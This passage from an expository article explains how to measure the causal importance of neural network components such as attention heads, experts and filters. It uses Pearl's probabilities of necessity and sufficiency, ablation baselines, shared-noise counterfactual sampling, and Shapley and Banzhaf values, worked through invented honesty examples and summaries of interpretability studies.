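If nothing is ever hurt, the difference is the share of helped cases, which is PNS. Dividing by p1 gives PN, and dividing by 1 − p0 gives PS. Tian and Pearl prove this under two assumptions. *Exogeneity* means that whether the cause is present has nothing to do with how a case would respond to it, as when a trial assigns treatment at random. *Monotonicity* means that the cause never prevents the effect. Under both assumptions, the three probabilities match measures from the previous section:

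| Pearl's probability | Formula | Matching measure |
|---|---|---|
| PNS | p1 − p0 | Difference |
| PN | (p1 − p0) / p1 | Ratio, rescaled as 1 − 1/ratio |
| PS | (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0) | Causal power |

This makes the effect sizes more concrete. If none of the features X, Y and Z ever prevents an honest answer, Y ranked first on the ratio because it is the most necessary of the three, and X ranked first on causal power because it is the most sufficient.

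The measures are identical only when monotonicity holds. H2 has a difference of 0.20 and a PNS of 0.30, so they are different quantities, although Comolatti and Hoel conclude from these identities that Pearl independently recreated older measures. Tian and Pearl complain that epidemiologists use the formulas as measures of attribution without stating the assumptions that would justify it.

Without monotonicity, p1 and p0 give only a range. The share of hurt cases can't be negative, so PNS is at least p1 − p0. The shares of always and never cases can't be negative either, so PNS is at most p1 and at most 1 − p0. For H1 and H2,

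0.20 ≤ PNS ≤ 0.50.

At the top of the range, the head would help on 50 dilemmas and hurt on 30, with 20 always honest and none never honest. That head would also have a p1 of 0.70 and a p0 of 0.50. With exogeneity, PN could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.71 and PS anywhere from 0.40 to 1. A larger trial wouldn't narrow these ranges, because they don't come from sampling error. Tian and Pearl show that they can't be narrowed without further assumptions. Partial knowledge of how the causes are connected can sometimes narrow them, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses it to rule out some possibilities.

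The lower bound can be useful on its own. Courts have often treated a ratio above 2 as the threshold for legal responsibility, and Tian and Pearl point out that this rule is cautious if exposure was unrelated to other risks. PN is then at least 1 − 1/ratio, even if the exposure protects some people, so a ratio above 2 guarantees a PN above 0.5. Feature Y had a ratio of 8, so at least 87.5% of the honest answers given with Y on would not have been honest with Y off.

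### Counting the types in a network

An experimenter studying a network can find a single value for PNS rather than a range. Running each dilemma with the head on and again with it off shows which type the dilemma is, and the experimenter can then calculate PNS by counting. These two runs reveal the joint event in the definition of PNS, so Tian and Pearl's remark that nobody can ever observe that event applies to patients but not to networks.

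In the first section's invented example, the model answered honestly in both runs on 58 dilemmas, only with the head on for 32, only with the head off for 2, and in neither run for 8. PNS is therefore 0.32, PN is 32/90 or 0.36, and PS is 32/40 or 0.80. The formulas that assume monotonicity give 0.30, 0.33 and 0.75. These values are close to the first three because the head prevented an honest answer on only two dilemmas.

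The counts can also change a ranking that the formulas can't. In an ordinary ablation experiment, the difference, the ratio and causal power all give the same order. Suppose that a third head, H3, helps on 25 dilemmas and never hurts, with 45 always honest. Its p1 is 0.70, like the others', and its p0 is 0.45. All three formulas put H3 above H2, because removing it leaves fewer honest answers. Counting puts H2 first on each of Pearl's probabilities:

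| | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.20 | **0.25** |
| PNS | **0.30** | 0.25 |
| PN | **0.43** | 0.36 |
| PS | **0.60** | 0.45 |

Neither order is wrong. Someone deciding which head to protect to keep the model's overall honesty rate high should choose H3, but H2 does more to determine which dilemmas get an honest answer.

PNS has a serious weakness here because it does not account for harm. A head that helped on 30 dilemmas and hurt on 30 would have no effect on the overall rate, but its PNS would be 0.30, the same as H2's. A paper that reports PNS should therefore also report the share of hurt prompts. This share can be calculated from the same pair of runs, and it shows whether monotonicity was a reasonable assumption.

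### The baseline

A prompt's type depends on the baseline, which is the value that replaces a head's output when the head is turned off. A head might be necessary on a dilemma when the baseline is zero, because later layers have never received zeros from it, but unnecessary when the baseline is its average output. The dilemma is then "helped" with the zero baseline and "always" with the average one. PN and PNS therefore depend on the baseline as well as the head, so two papers' figures are comparable only if the baselines match.

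In resample ablation the baseline is a random draw, so a dilemma may not have a single type. Suppose an experimenter replaces the head's output with its output on each of ten other prompts, and the honest answer disappears for four of them. The experimenter can use the same replacement prompt throughout, or count this dilemma as 0.4 of a helped one and state that the score averages over replacements. Drawing a new replacement for each head would mix differences between heads with differences between draws.

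### Sampling noise

Language models often sample their words from probabilities computed from the logits, so an answer can change between two runs by chance. Suppose the model picks the honest option on a certain dilemma with probability 0.5, and a head has no influence on that choice. If the experimenter samples one answer with the head on and another with it off, the first will be honest and the second not in a quarter of such pairs, so the head would get a PNS of 0.25 despite having no influence.

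The two runs must use the same random numbers to avoid this. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) does this with the *Gumbel-max trick*, which adds a random number to each option's logit and picks the option with the highest total. If the numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve, each option wins with exactly the probability the model gave it. Once the numbers are fixed, the answer depends only on the prompt and the network, so the experimenter can switch the head off and rerun the model with the same numbers. If nobody saved the numbers behind a text the model has already produced, the paper's algorithm samples numbers that would have led to that text. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses the same random numbers for two separate models, a smaller and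 a larger version of Llama.

Sharing the noise fixes the problem of the useless head, but PNS now depends on how the noise enters. Suppose a head raises the probability of the honest option on one dilemma from 0.5 to 0.7. With separate draws, the chance of an honest answer only with the head on is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. With shared Gumbel noise it is 0.20, because the head raises the honest option's logit relative to the loyal option's, and with the same random numbers this can't turn an honest answer into a loyal one. With two options, the Gumbel method therefore guarantees monotonicity within each dilemma, so a head can't make the answer honest under some draws and loyal under others. The head may still lower the probability of the honest option on other dilemmas.

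With three options, even two methods that both share their noise can disagree. Suppose the woman with the cheating brother can tell his wife, urge him to confess, or keep the secret:

| | Tell | Urge | Keep secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head on | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Head off | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The head has no effect on how often the model chooses "urge", but the PNS for "urge" still depends on the sampler. A simple sampler could draw one number between 0 and 1 and go through the options in order, so that the model chooses "urge" between 0.3 and 0.6 with the head on and between 0.1 and 0.4 with it off. These ranges overlap only between 0.3 and 0.4, so the PNS is 0.20. With Gumbel noise, the model chooses "urge" in both runs with probability 0.25, so the PNS is only 0.05. Experiments on the probabilities alone can't show which value is right, because both samplers reproduce the table.

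Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the Gumbel method is one of several natural choices. They defend it on the grounds that it matches a standard model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes the motivation as mainly practical, and considers leaving the sampler out of the causal model and treating each word as random. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the Gumbel method also makes whatever word the model actually produced more likely in the counterfactual run. In the two-option example, an honest answer with the head on raises the chance of an honest answer with it off from 0.5 to 0.71, so PN is 0.29 rather than the 0.5 that separate draws would give.

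The easiest way to avoid these problems is to always take the option with the highest logit. Each dilemma then has a definite type, and we don't have to justify a noise model. However, a head that lowers the probability of honesty on a dilemma from 0.9 to 0.6 appears to have no effect there, because honesty is still the top choice. Someone who studies a model as people use it, with sampling, may find that unacceptable, and should then report the sampler along with the score.

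### How "on" and "off" arise

PN applies to cases where the component was on, and PS to cases where it was off. A drug trial assigns people to the two groups at random. A head in a working network is always on, so there are no natural "off" cases to which PS could apply. The usual solution is to run every prompt both ways, as in the tables above, which amounts to assigning "on" and "off" independently of the prompt.

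Learned features are naturally off on some inputs. Suppose that a feature fires on 40 of 100 dilemmas. The model is honest on 30 of these 40, and clamping the feature off removes 12 of the honest answers. The feature doesn't fire on the other 60 dilemmas. The model is not honest on 24 of them, and clamping the feature on makes it honest on 6 of the 24. Suppose also that there are no dilemmas where the feature stops the model from being honest. The probability of necessity (PN) is then 12/30, or 0.40, and the probability of sufficiency (PS) is 6/24, or 0.25, so the feature seems more necessary than sufficient.

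Now ignore where the feature naturally fires and run all 100 dilemmas both ways. The model is honest on 72 with the feature on and on 54 with it off. PN is 18/72, or 0.25, and PS is 18/46, or 0.39. The feature now seems more sufficient than necessary, even though no answer has changed. PNS is 0.18 either way, because it doesn't depend on where the feature fires. Tian and Pearl give the general relation:

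PNS = P(on, Y = 1) × PN + P(off, Y = 0) × PS.

With natural firing, this is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.18.

Both versions of PN are legitimate. The first applies to the honest answers that the feature took part in, and the second applies when someone has clamped the feature on everywhere. The second is more relevant to steering a model, because an engineer would clamp the feature in that way.

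### Two meanings of sufficiency

Interpretability papers usually call a component "sufficient" if it passes a restoration test, which is not what Pearl's PS measures. To find PS, the experimenter takes a dilemma on which the behaviour is absent with the head off, and tests whether switching the head back on produces the behaviour, with the rest of the model working normally on the same dilemma. A restoration test measures whether the head's output can bring back the behaviour when the components that the head doesn't influence keep the values that a corrupted prompt gave them.

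Suppose a model recommends confession only if one head passes on the fact of the affair and another passes on the wife's ignorance of it. With only the first head off, the model doesn't recommend confession, and switching that head back on restores the recommendation. The first head's probability of sufficiency (PS) is therefore 1, as is the second head's. If the corrupted prompt mentions neither the affair nor the wife's ignorance, the model still doesn't recommend confession when either head alone is restored, so each has a restoration score of 0.

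Pearl's version has a further drawback when the intact model shows the behaviour on every prompt, which is also when causal power produces ties. Switching a component back on restores the intact network, so PS is 1 for every component that was necessary on at least one prompt and undefined for the rest. A restoration test adds information in this case because PS can't distinguish one important component from another.

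### Whether a rerun is counterfactual evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often claim more than their experiments can support. They rank claims on Pearl's ladder of causation, which has associations on the lowest rung, the effects of interventions on the middle one, and counterfactuals on the top one. A counterfactual is what would have happened in the same case if something had been different. They say ablation and patching support claims about how an edit changes a metric over a set of prompts. They consider counterfactual claims about a single prompt under an unobserved intervention "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision".

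Pearl's three probabilities are all counterfactual, which puts them on the top rung of his causal ladder. If the argument applied to them without qualification, an ablation study could report p1 and p0 but not how often a head was necessary. The warning is sound for a paper that reports only averages, as H1 and H2 show. Ravfogel and colleagues make the same point formally. Two causal models can predict the same results for every intervention and still differ on individual counterfactuals.

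But the warning concerns interventions that nobody observed, and rerunning the model with the head off lets us observe the intervention. If the output is deterministic and the baseline is fixed, the second run shows what the model would have answered on that dilemma with the head off, because only that one part of the computation was changed. Joshi and colleagues seem to allow for this in their example of a prompt that tricked a model into complying with a harmful request. In that example, top-rung evidence supports the claim that a certain change to the activations would have made the model refuse in that run. They object only to extending the claim to other inputs without a further model of the structure.

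Their argument is stronger against broader conclusions. Suppose that a head has a PN of 0.43 on 100 dilemmas. This doesn't show that the head represents honesty, that no other part of the network would pass the same test, or that the PN would be similar on dilemmas about money. It also doesn't show which smaller edit would have changed a given answer. Finding that out would take many more runs. When the outputs are sampled, the counterfactual also depends on an assumption about the noise in the rerun.

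### Networks scored on both tests

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, tested necessity and sufficiency on the same examples. They showed the flags of 50 countries to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text, and asked it for each country's capital. They repeated each question with a plain grey image and kept the flags for which the model answered correctly only when it saw the flag. The component they tested was the part of the model's internal state along a set of directions associated with the country.

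For the necessity test, Huang and Wang overwrote this part of the state in the flag run with its value from the grey run and checked whether the answer became wrong. For the sufficiency test, they copied it from the flag run into the grey run and checked whether the answer became right. With their largest set of directions, the country information restored about 85% of the answers. It passed both tests on only 15% of the examples, which is seven or eight flags at most. Most of the correct answers therefore stayed correct when information that could have produced them was removed. Huang and Wang suggest that other components also support those answers, which the sufficiency test alone would not have shown.

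When they instead edited the directions associated with the capital itself, the larger sets restored nearly every answer, and examples that passed the necessity test usually passed the sufficiency test too. They also compared nine models from three families on the country test. In each family, the larger models depended on the country information less often. Sufficiency rose with size in the Gemma and DeepSeek models but fell in the Qwen models, so necessity and sufficiency don't always change in the same direction.

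The combined rate is stricter than PNS, although it looks like the same quantity. Every example they kept has a correct answer with the component on, so their necessity rate is already both PN and PNS, with the grey run as the baseline. The second test also requires the component to restore the answer in the grey run. Pearl's PS would have been 1 for every set of directions that passed the necessity test on at least one example, so it would not have shown the contrast between 85% and 15%.

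Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, used both tests to choose attention heads. They gave five language models a record containing a website's name and IP address and asked for one of the two. A control prompt contained the same record but asked for the website's category. A head's necessity score was the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer when they replaced the head's output on the first prompt with its output on the control prompt. Its sufficiency score was the rise in the log-probability of that same answer on the control prompt when they copied in the head's output from the first prompt. They excluded heads whose removal harmed other tasks at least as much as this one, then kept the 20 with the highest sum of the two scores. Further filtering left one to nine heads per model.

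When they tested these final heads together, the necessity scores were close to zero while the sufficiency scores were often large:

| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.103 | 9.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.000 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.020 | 2.04 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.000 | 3.33 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.000 | 0.18 |

Kadir and colleagues explain that the models were already almost certain of the correct answer, which left little room for a drop. They are partly right. Near certainty makes moderate effects look tiny, but a log-probability can still fall without limit. They report a log-probability of −0.0001 for two of the models. If the heads add 5 to the correct answer's lead over the alternatives, removing them would lower such a model's confidence from 99.99% to about 98.5%, a necessity score of roughly 0.015. Adding the same 5 in the control run, where the answer is very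 unlikely, would give a sufficiency score of almost 5. So a necessity score near zero shows that the model can still answer without these heads, but they may still contribute to the answer.

The same asymmetry makes it risky to add the scores. If necessity is usually below 0.1 and sufficiency can exceed 9, necessity has little influence on the ranking. A sum would also rank a head with scores of 0 and 9 above one with 4 and 4, although only the second passes both tests. Checking both on each prompt, as Huang and Wang did, avoids this.

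The selected heads restored the answer better than the same number of random heads in every model. Kadir and colleagues also ran a second search that removed heads cumulatively, at each step choosing the one whose removal did the most further damage. Its selection shared only three to five heads with the original 20, but removing it did just as much damage. The first ranking reflects each head's effect while the others are intact, and the second search shows that a head's importance can look quite different once some of the others are gone.

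## Third view: causal strength is a fair share of the total

In their second search, Kadir and colleagues found that a head's importance can change once other heads are removed. An experimenter who tests each head only in the intact network, or only on its own, will miss this. The Shapley value averages a head's effect over every combination of the other heads. In the terms of Shapley's cooperative games, the components are the players and the behaviour is the winnings.

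Imagine starting from a network with every component ablated and switching the components back on one at a time, in a random order. Each component gets credit for whatever change in v it makes when it joins. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all n! possible orders:

φ(i) = average over orders of [v(components before i, plus i) − v(components before i)].

Many orders put the same set S before component i. Grouping them gives an equivalent sum over all the sets S that don't include i:

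φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S plus i) − v(S)].

Here |S| is the number of components in S, and the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly those components come before i.

In the two-head model from the first section, the probability of an honest answer was 0.5 with neither head, 0.7 with only A, 0.6 with only B and 0.9 with both. Head A adds 0.2 if it joins first and 0.3 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. Head B adds 0.1 or 0.2, so its value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.4, which is the whole gain from having both heads. A's share of that gain is 62.5%, while its ablation drop of 0.3 was 75% of the gain.

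### What the axioms mean for a neuron

Other rules, such as giving every component the same amount, also produce shares that add up to the total. The main argument for Shapley's rule is that it is the only one that satisfies all four conditions listed in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025).

- *Zero contribution.* A component that never changes v, whichever others are intact, gets zero. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of a neuron whose parameters are all zero. A neuron that makes no difference to the intact network can still get a share, because it may matter once other neurons are gone.
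- *Symmetry.* Two components get equal shares if adding either of them to any set of the others has the same effect. Two neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights are an example.
- *Additivity.* If v is the sum of two metrics, a component's share of v is the sum of its shares of those metrics. A head's share of the honesty rate over 1,000 dilemmas is therefore the average of its shares on the individual dilemmas. Ghorbani and Zou imagine several hospitals that can't pool their patients' data. Each could calculate the neurons' shares on its own patients, and the results could then be added up.
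- *Efficiency.* The shares add up to v(all) − v(none), the difference between the intact network and one with every component ablated. If only the attention heads count as components, the rest of the network stays on throughout, and the shares divide only what the heads add to it.

Additivity does not extend to changes of scale. Suppose the logit difference is 0 with two heads ablated, and restoring one head adds 4 to it while restoring the other adds 2. The stronger head's share of the gain is 67% when measured by the logit difference, but only 60% when measured by the probability of an honest answer, because the probability is already close to 1 when whichever head is restored second joins.

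### A gate and two interchangeable heads

Suppose that a model recommends confession only if head G works together with at least one of two other heads, R1 and R2. Perhaps R1 and R2 each retrieve the fact of the brother's affair, and G passes it on to the later layers. The coalition value v is 1 if G and at least one of R1 and R2 are intact, and 0 otherwise. There are six possible orders:

| Order of joining | Head that completes the behaviour |
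|---|---|
| G, R1, R2 | R1 |
| G, R2, R1 | R2 |
| R1, G, R2 | G |
| R2, G, R1 | G |
| R1, R2, G | G |
| R2, R1, G | G |

The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for G and 1/6 each for R1 and R2. Ordinary ablation, which removes one head at a time, would give G a score of 1 and R1 and R2 scores of 0, because either R1 or R2 is enough when the other is removed. The Shapley values give R1 and R2 some credit because at least one of them is needed.

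The same example shows why the axioms allow only one answer. Ghorbani and Zou adapt Shapley's proof, which breaks any v into simple games in which a certain group must all be present. Here,

v = [G and R1 present] + [G and R2 present] − [all three present],

where each bracket is 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. Within each bracket, the members of the group are interchangeable and nobody else contributes, so symmetry, zero contribution and efficiency together require an equal split. Additivity then requires adding up the pieces. G gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and R1 gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

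The *Banzhaf value*, another index from game theory, uses the same marginal contributions but gives every set S the same weight, 1/2^(n − 1). As *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (2020) explains, it considers subsets of players and ignores the order in which they join. G completes the behaviour when added to three of the four sets of other heads, so its Banzhaf value is 3/4. R1 completes it only when added to G alone, so its value is 1/4, and R2's is the same. These values add up to 1.25, so they are not shares of the total. Dividing each by 1.25 would make them add up to 1, but the divisor changes with the metric, so the results would no longer satisfy additivity.

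### An average of difference measures

Each marginal contribution, v(S plus i) − v(S), is the difference measure from the first view, p1 − p0, for component i when the components in S are intact and the others are ablated. Like Eells's formula, the Shapley and Banzhaf values average this difference over contexts, but they weight the contexts differently.

The weights are easier to compare if the experimenter chooses the context at random, leaving each of the other components intact with probability q. The Banzhaf value is the expected difference a component makes when q is 0.5, because every set of other components is then equally likely. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (2019) describes the same equivalence for databases, where researchers had independently defined the "causal effect" of a record by assuming that each other record was present with probability 0.5. The Shapley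 value is the average of the expected difference as q runs from 0 to 1. In the gate example, G makes a difference unless both R1 and R2 are missing, so its expected difference is 1 − (1 − q)². This gives G a Banzhaf value of 3/4 and a Shapley value of 2/3. R1 makes a difference only if G is present and R2 is missing, so its expected difference is q(1 − q), which gives it a Banzhaf value of 1/4 and a Shapley value of 1/6.

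Ordinary ablation and testing a component alone are the two ends of the same scale:

| Other components | G | R1 | R2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All intact (q = 1, ordinary ablation) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each intact with probability 0.5 (Banzhaf) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| Average over all q (Shapley) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| None intact (q = 0, component alone) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ablation scores add up to 1 in this example, but only the Shapley values always add up to the total. If we weighted the contexts by how often they occur in normal use, as Eells proposed, only the first row would count. Choosing the Shapley value over ordinary ablation therefore means deciding that a component's effect when other parts of the network are missing should count towards its strength.

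### Neuron Shapley

Researchers had used Shapley values to prune small networks before 2020, but the values cannot be calculated exactly for a large one. Ghorbani and Zou made it practical to estimate them for all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into the thousand categories of the ImageNet dataset. They used accuracy as v and mean ablation to remove filters, and did not retrain the network afterwards.

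1. Put the filters in a random order and measure the intact network's accuracy on a batch of 128 images.
2. Ablate the filters one at a time in that order. Each drop in accuracy is a sample of that filter's marginal contribution.
3. Stop when accuracy falls below a threshold, and record zero for all the remaining filters.
4. Update each filter's average contribution and a confidence interval around it.
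5. Draw a new order and repeat, measuring only the filters whose intervals still contain the 100th-largest average. Finish when there are none left.

Step 3 is the *truncation*, which saves roughly nine tenths of the work. Step 5 uses an idea from *multi-armed bandit* problems, in which a gambler has to work out which slot machines pay best without wasting plays on the others. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network, it cut the number of samples needed to 8.7% of what plain random sampling required, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with the ranking from plain sampling. The Inception-v3 run still took 21 hours on 100 machines. Truncation also has a small theoretical drawback. No component gets credit for the accuracy that remains when the algorithm stops, so the estimated shares add up to less than the full total.

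A few filters mattered far more than the rest. Ablating the ten with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and ablating the top 20 cut it to 8%. Ablating 20 random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou also ranked filters by *neuron conductance*, which estimates importance from gradients (how sensitively the output responds to small changes), and had to remove twice as many as with Shapley values to reduce accuracy to chance. For single categories, such as zebras, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values did more damage than removing those ranked highest by the size of their weights, the strength of their response or the accuracy lost when each is ablated alone.

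The comparison with single ablation is the most relevant because the two methods average the same differences in different ways. The test favors the Shapley value, though, because the network has already lost nineteen filters when an experimenter removes the twentieth, and only the Shapley value accounts for a filter's effect in such networks.

Shapley values can be negative, so they are useful for finding harmful components. Ghorbani and Zou trained SqueezeNet to classify the gender of faces, then used its accuracy on a demographically balanced set of faces as v. Ablating the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%. Choosing filters by conductance instead raised the average to at most 88.7%, after removing 105 filters. Ghorbani and Zou calculated the values on half of the images and tested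 on the other half, so the improvement isn't just a result of fitting the test data. They call these filters "responsible" for the bias, but the bias may have come from the training data. The experiment supports the narrower claim that the network classifies the faces more accurately without these filters.

The shares also depend heavily on what v measures. When v measured an attacker's success at fooling Inception-v3 with altered images, the ranking of filters had a correlation of only 0.3 with the accuracy ranking. Ablating the top 16 filters in the attack ranking cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by seven percentage points. However, an attacker who knew about the change could adapt to it.

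### Heads, experts and layers in language models

In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) applied the method to the 144 attention heads of XLM-R, a multilingual language model they had trained further on English examples only. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 15 languages, they removed the four to nine heads whose Shapley values were negative with high confidence. Accuracy rose in every language, by 1.59 points on average, whereas removing the same number of random heads lowered it in almost all of them. One head had a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the 14 other languages.

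On a second task, labelling parts of speech, removing 18 heads raised accuracy in Chinese from 50.2% to 62.6%. Removing 18 random heads also raised it, to 55.3%, so some of the gain did not depend on which heads were removed. For seven of the 13 languages in this task, the method found no harmful heads. The method needed about 100 times as much computation as a gradient-based score.

Dixit and colleagues scored larger parts of a larger model, Mixtral-8x7B. Each of its 32 layers has eight *experts*, sub-networks that process different words, and a router chooses two of them for each word. Estimating the values of all 256 experts from 1,000 random orders took almost nine days on one graphics processor. The experts in the middle layers contributed a lot to arithmetic and very little to recalling capital cities. One expert stood out on every task. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16%,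 from 87.8%, while removing the seven other experts in its layer made no significant difference.

Dixit and colleagues then tested the arithmetic ranking on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the intact model solves about 65% of the time. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest values reduced accuracy by 14%. Removing a single expert with a high value reduced it by about as much, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. The ranking therefore worked on problems that they had not used to calculate it.

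In small image networks, they also checked whether weights alone would rank neurons the same way as Shapley values. With about 50 hidden neurons and no regularisation (a penalty on large weights during training), the average size of a neuron's weights had almost no correlation with its Shapley value, but the correlation was high with regularisation. Weights can therefore be a useful shortcut in some networks, but they aren't reliable in general.

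A head can itself be divided. It compares a *query*, which represents what the head is looking for, with a *key* for each earlier word, and copies information called a *value* from the words that match. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, treat these three channels as players. Each channel takes its activations either from a clean prompt or from a corrupted one, so there are only eight combinations, and they can calculate the Shapley values exactly. The query's value is

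φ(Q) = 1/3 [v(Q) − v(none)] + 1/6 [v(QK) − v(K)] + 1/6 [v(QV) − v(V)] + 1/3 [v(QKV) − v(KV)].

They applied this to sentences such as "After Mary and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a bottle to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The query got most of the credit in the heads that copy the name into the answer, and the key got most of it in the heads that direct attention away from the repeated name. Here v measures how closely the head's output points in the direction that distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one, not whether the model gives the right answer. The shares therefore describe what shapes the head's output, and that output may have little effect on the model's behaviour.

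A score can use Shapley's formula without being causal. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) calculates approximate Shapley values for heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama, but its v is the entropy of the heads' attention patterns, a measure of how varied those patterns are. It calculates v by recording the heads, without ablating any of them.

These studies of language models divide credit among at most a few hundred heads, layers or experts. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) scores whole layers, and estimates that an exact calculation for 32 layers would need 32 × 2^32 evaluations. Storing and reusing the results would cut that to 2^32, which is still more than four billion. Scoring individual neurons in a large language model can take millions of evaluations for even a single untruncated order, because each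 neuron requires one. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026), which scores neurons in networks that learn one task after another, relies on Ghorbani and Zou's combination of random orders, truncation and bandit sampling.

### Shapley values as gains in sufficiency

The Shapley value is also connected to the second view. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) study the features of a model's input, such as a loan applicant's income, in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, but their argument carries over to components. They hold a set S of features at their actual values, draw the other features at random, and check whether the model's output stays the same. The proportion of draws in which it does is v(S) in Shapley's formula and also, by their definition, the probability that S is sufficient for the output. The Shapley value of a feature is therefore the average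 amount by which adding it to a random set of other features increases the probability that the set is sufficient.

They define sufficiency and necessity differently from Pearl. A component's sufficiency is how often the behaviour occurs in runs where the component is on, and its necessity is how often the component is on in runs where the behaviour occurs. They compare sufficiency to *precision*, the proportion of a medical test's positive results that are correct, and necessity to *recall*, the proportion of real cases that the test finds.

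The definitions give quite different values for the head in the first section's example, where the model answered honestly on 90 of 100 dilemmas with the head on and on 60 with it off. If both sets of runs count, Watson and colleagues' sufficiency is 90/100, or 0.90, and their necessity is 90/150, or 0.60. Pearl's probabilities of sufficiency and necessity were 0.80 and 0.36. By Watson and colleagues' definition, a head with no effect would have a necessity of 0.50, because it was on in half of the runs. The Shapley value avoids this problem because it averages gains in sufficiency, and a head with no effect adds none.

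Watson and colleagues consider the averaging a mistake, because it gives weight to irrelevant sets. They prefer to list the smallest sets whose sufficiency reaches a chosen threshold. In the gate example, the list would be {G, R1} and {G, R2}. This shows that G is required along with either R1 or R2, which would be hard to guess from the values 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Dixit and colleagues likewise acknowledge that individual contributions can't show which units overlap. But a list of sets can become very long in a network with hundreds of heads, and it gives no way to rank them.

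### Networks that never run

Most of the sets in Shapley's formula correspond to badly damaged networks. Ghorbani and Zou found that removing about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random breaks it, as does removing about 20% of SqueezeNet's. If filters are added in a typical order, Inception-v3 is therefore useless until about nine tenths of them are present. Nobody uses a network this damaged, so it isn't obvious why a filter's effect in one should count towards its importance in the working model.

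In practice, the most heavily damaged networks have little influence on the scores. Adding a filter to a broken network usually leaves it broken, so the filter's marginal contribution is close to zero, which is why Ghorbani and Zou can truncate the calculation. Nearly all of the credit comes from filters added in the last tenth of each order, so the scores are in effect an average of the difference measure over networks that lack up to 10% of their filters.

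The Banzhaf value gives every set of filters equal weight. With 17,216 filters, almost every set contains between 8,300 and 8,900 of them, so the Banzhaf value mostly averages over networks that are missing about half their filters. Nearly all of these networks are broken, so every filter would score close to zero and the ranking would mostly reflect noise. The Banzhaf value is better suited to small groups of components, or to networks that still work with half their components missing.

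Held and Yang stop each order when fewer than half of the heads remain, to reduce the influence of damaged networks. They compared the resulting ranking with one from ordinary Shapley estimates by removing more and more heads from XLM-R. Their version kept accuracy 1.6 points higher on average over all levels of pruning, and 15.1 points higher with 44% of the model left. Part of this advantage may come from less noisy estimates rather than a better choice of contexts. The scores also no longer satisfy efficiency. Averaging the gate example over q from 0.5 to 1 gives G a score of 11/12 and leaves R1 and R2 at 1/6, for a total of 1.25. A researcher who makes this change therefore can't use the axioms to justify the scores, or call them shares.

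How much the objection matters depends on what the scores are for. Someone who wants to prune or repair a network will run it with parts missing, so contexts with missing parts are relevant. What a head would do with forty others removed is less relevant to explaining why the intact model recommended confession, especially since the remaining layers would then be processing inputs unlike any they received in training.

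### Where one component ends and another begins

Shapley values also depend on how the experimenter divides up the network. In the gate example, if the experimenter counts R1 and R2 as a single component, R, the behaviour requires both G and R, so each gets 1/2. G's share falls from 2/3 to 1/2, even though nothing in the network has changed. If the experimenter instead splits G into two parts that are both needed, and keeps R as one component, the behaviour requires all three components. Each gets 1/3, so the two parts of G have a combined share of 2/3.

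The Banzhaf value has a milder version of this problem. If two components merge, their joint Banzhaf value is always the sum of their separate values, so R gets 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. But G's value still falls from 3/4 to 1/2. In an ordinary ablation experiment, G's score is 1 however the experimenter divides the other heads, because the experiment leaves them all intact.

The problem is less serious when the architecture provides an obvious unit that everybody uses, such as the attention head. It is worse for learned features, because the experimenter chooses how many to extract, and extracting more may divide one feature into several. Dividing credit in stages can limit the problem. Saurez and colleagues fix a head's own score first and then split it among its channels, so the head's total doesn't depend on how many channels it has. Someone still has to choose the units for the first stage, and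 a head's 20% share means little without a list of the other players.

### Whether the axioms suit explanation

Shapley designed his rule to divide money. Its axioms are reasonable requirements for a fair division, but several critics deny that they are the right ones for an explanation. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), by Kumar and colleagues, argues that Shapley values have mathematical properties unsuited to explanation and that they don't give people what they look for in one. Watson and colleagues quote its observation that, without a standard way to interpret the numbers, "developers rely on their own mental model of what the values represent". Kumar and colleagues would restrict the values to narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

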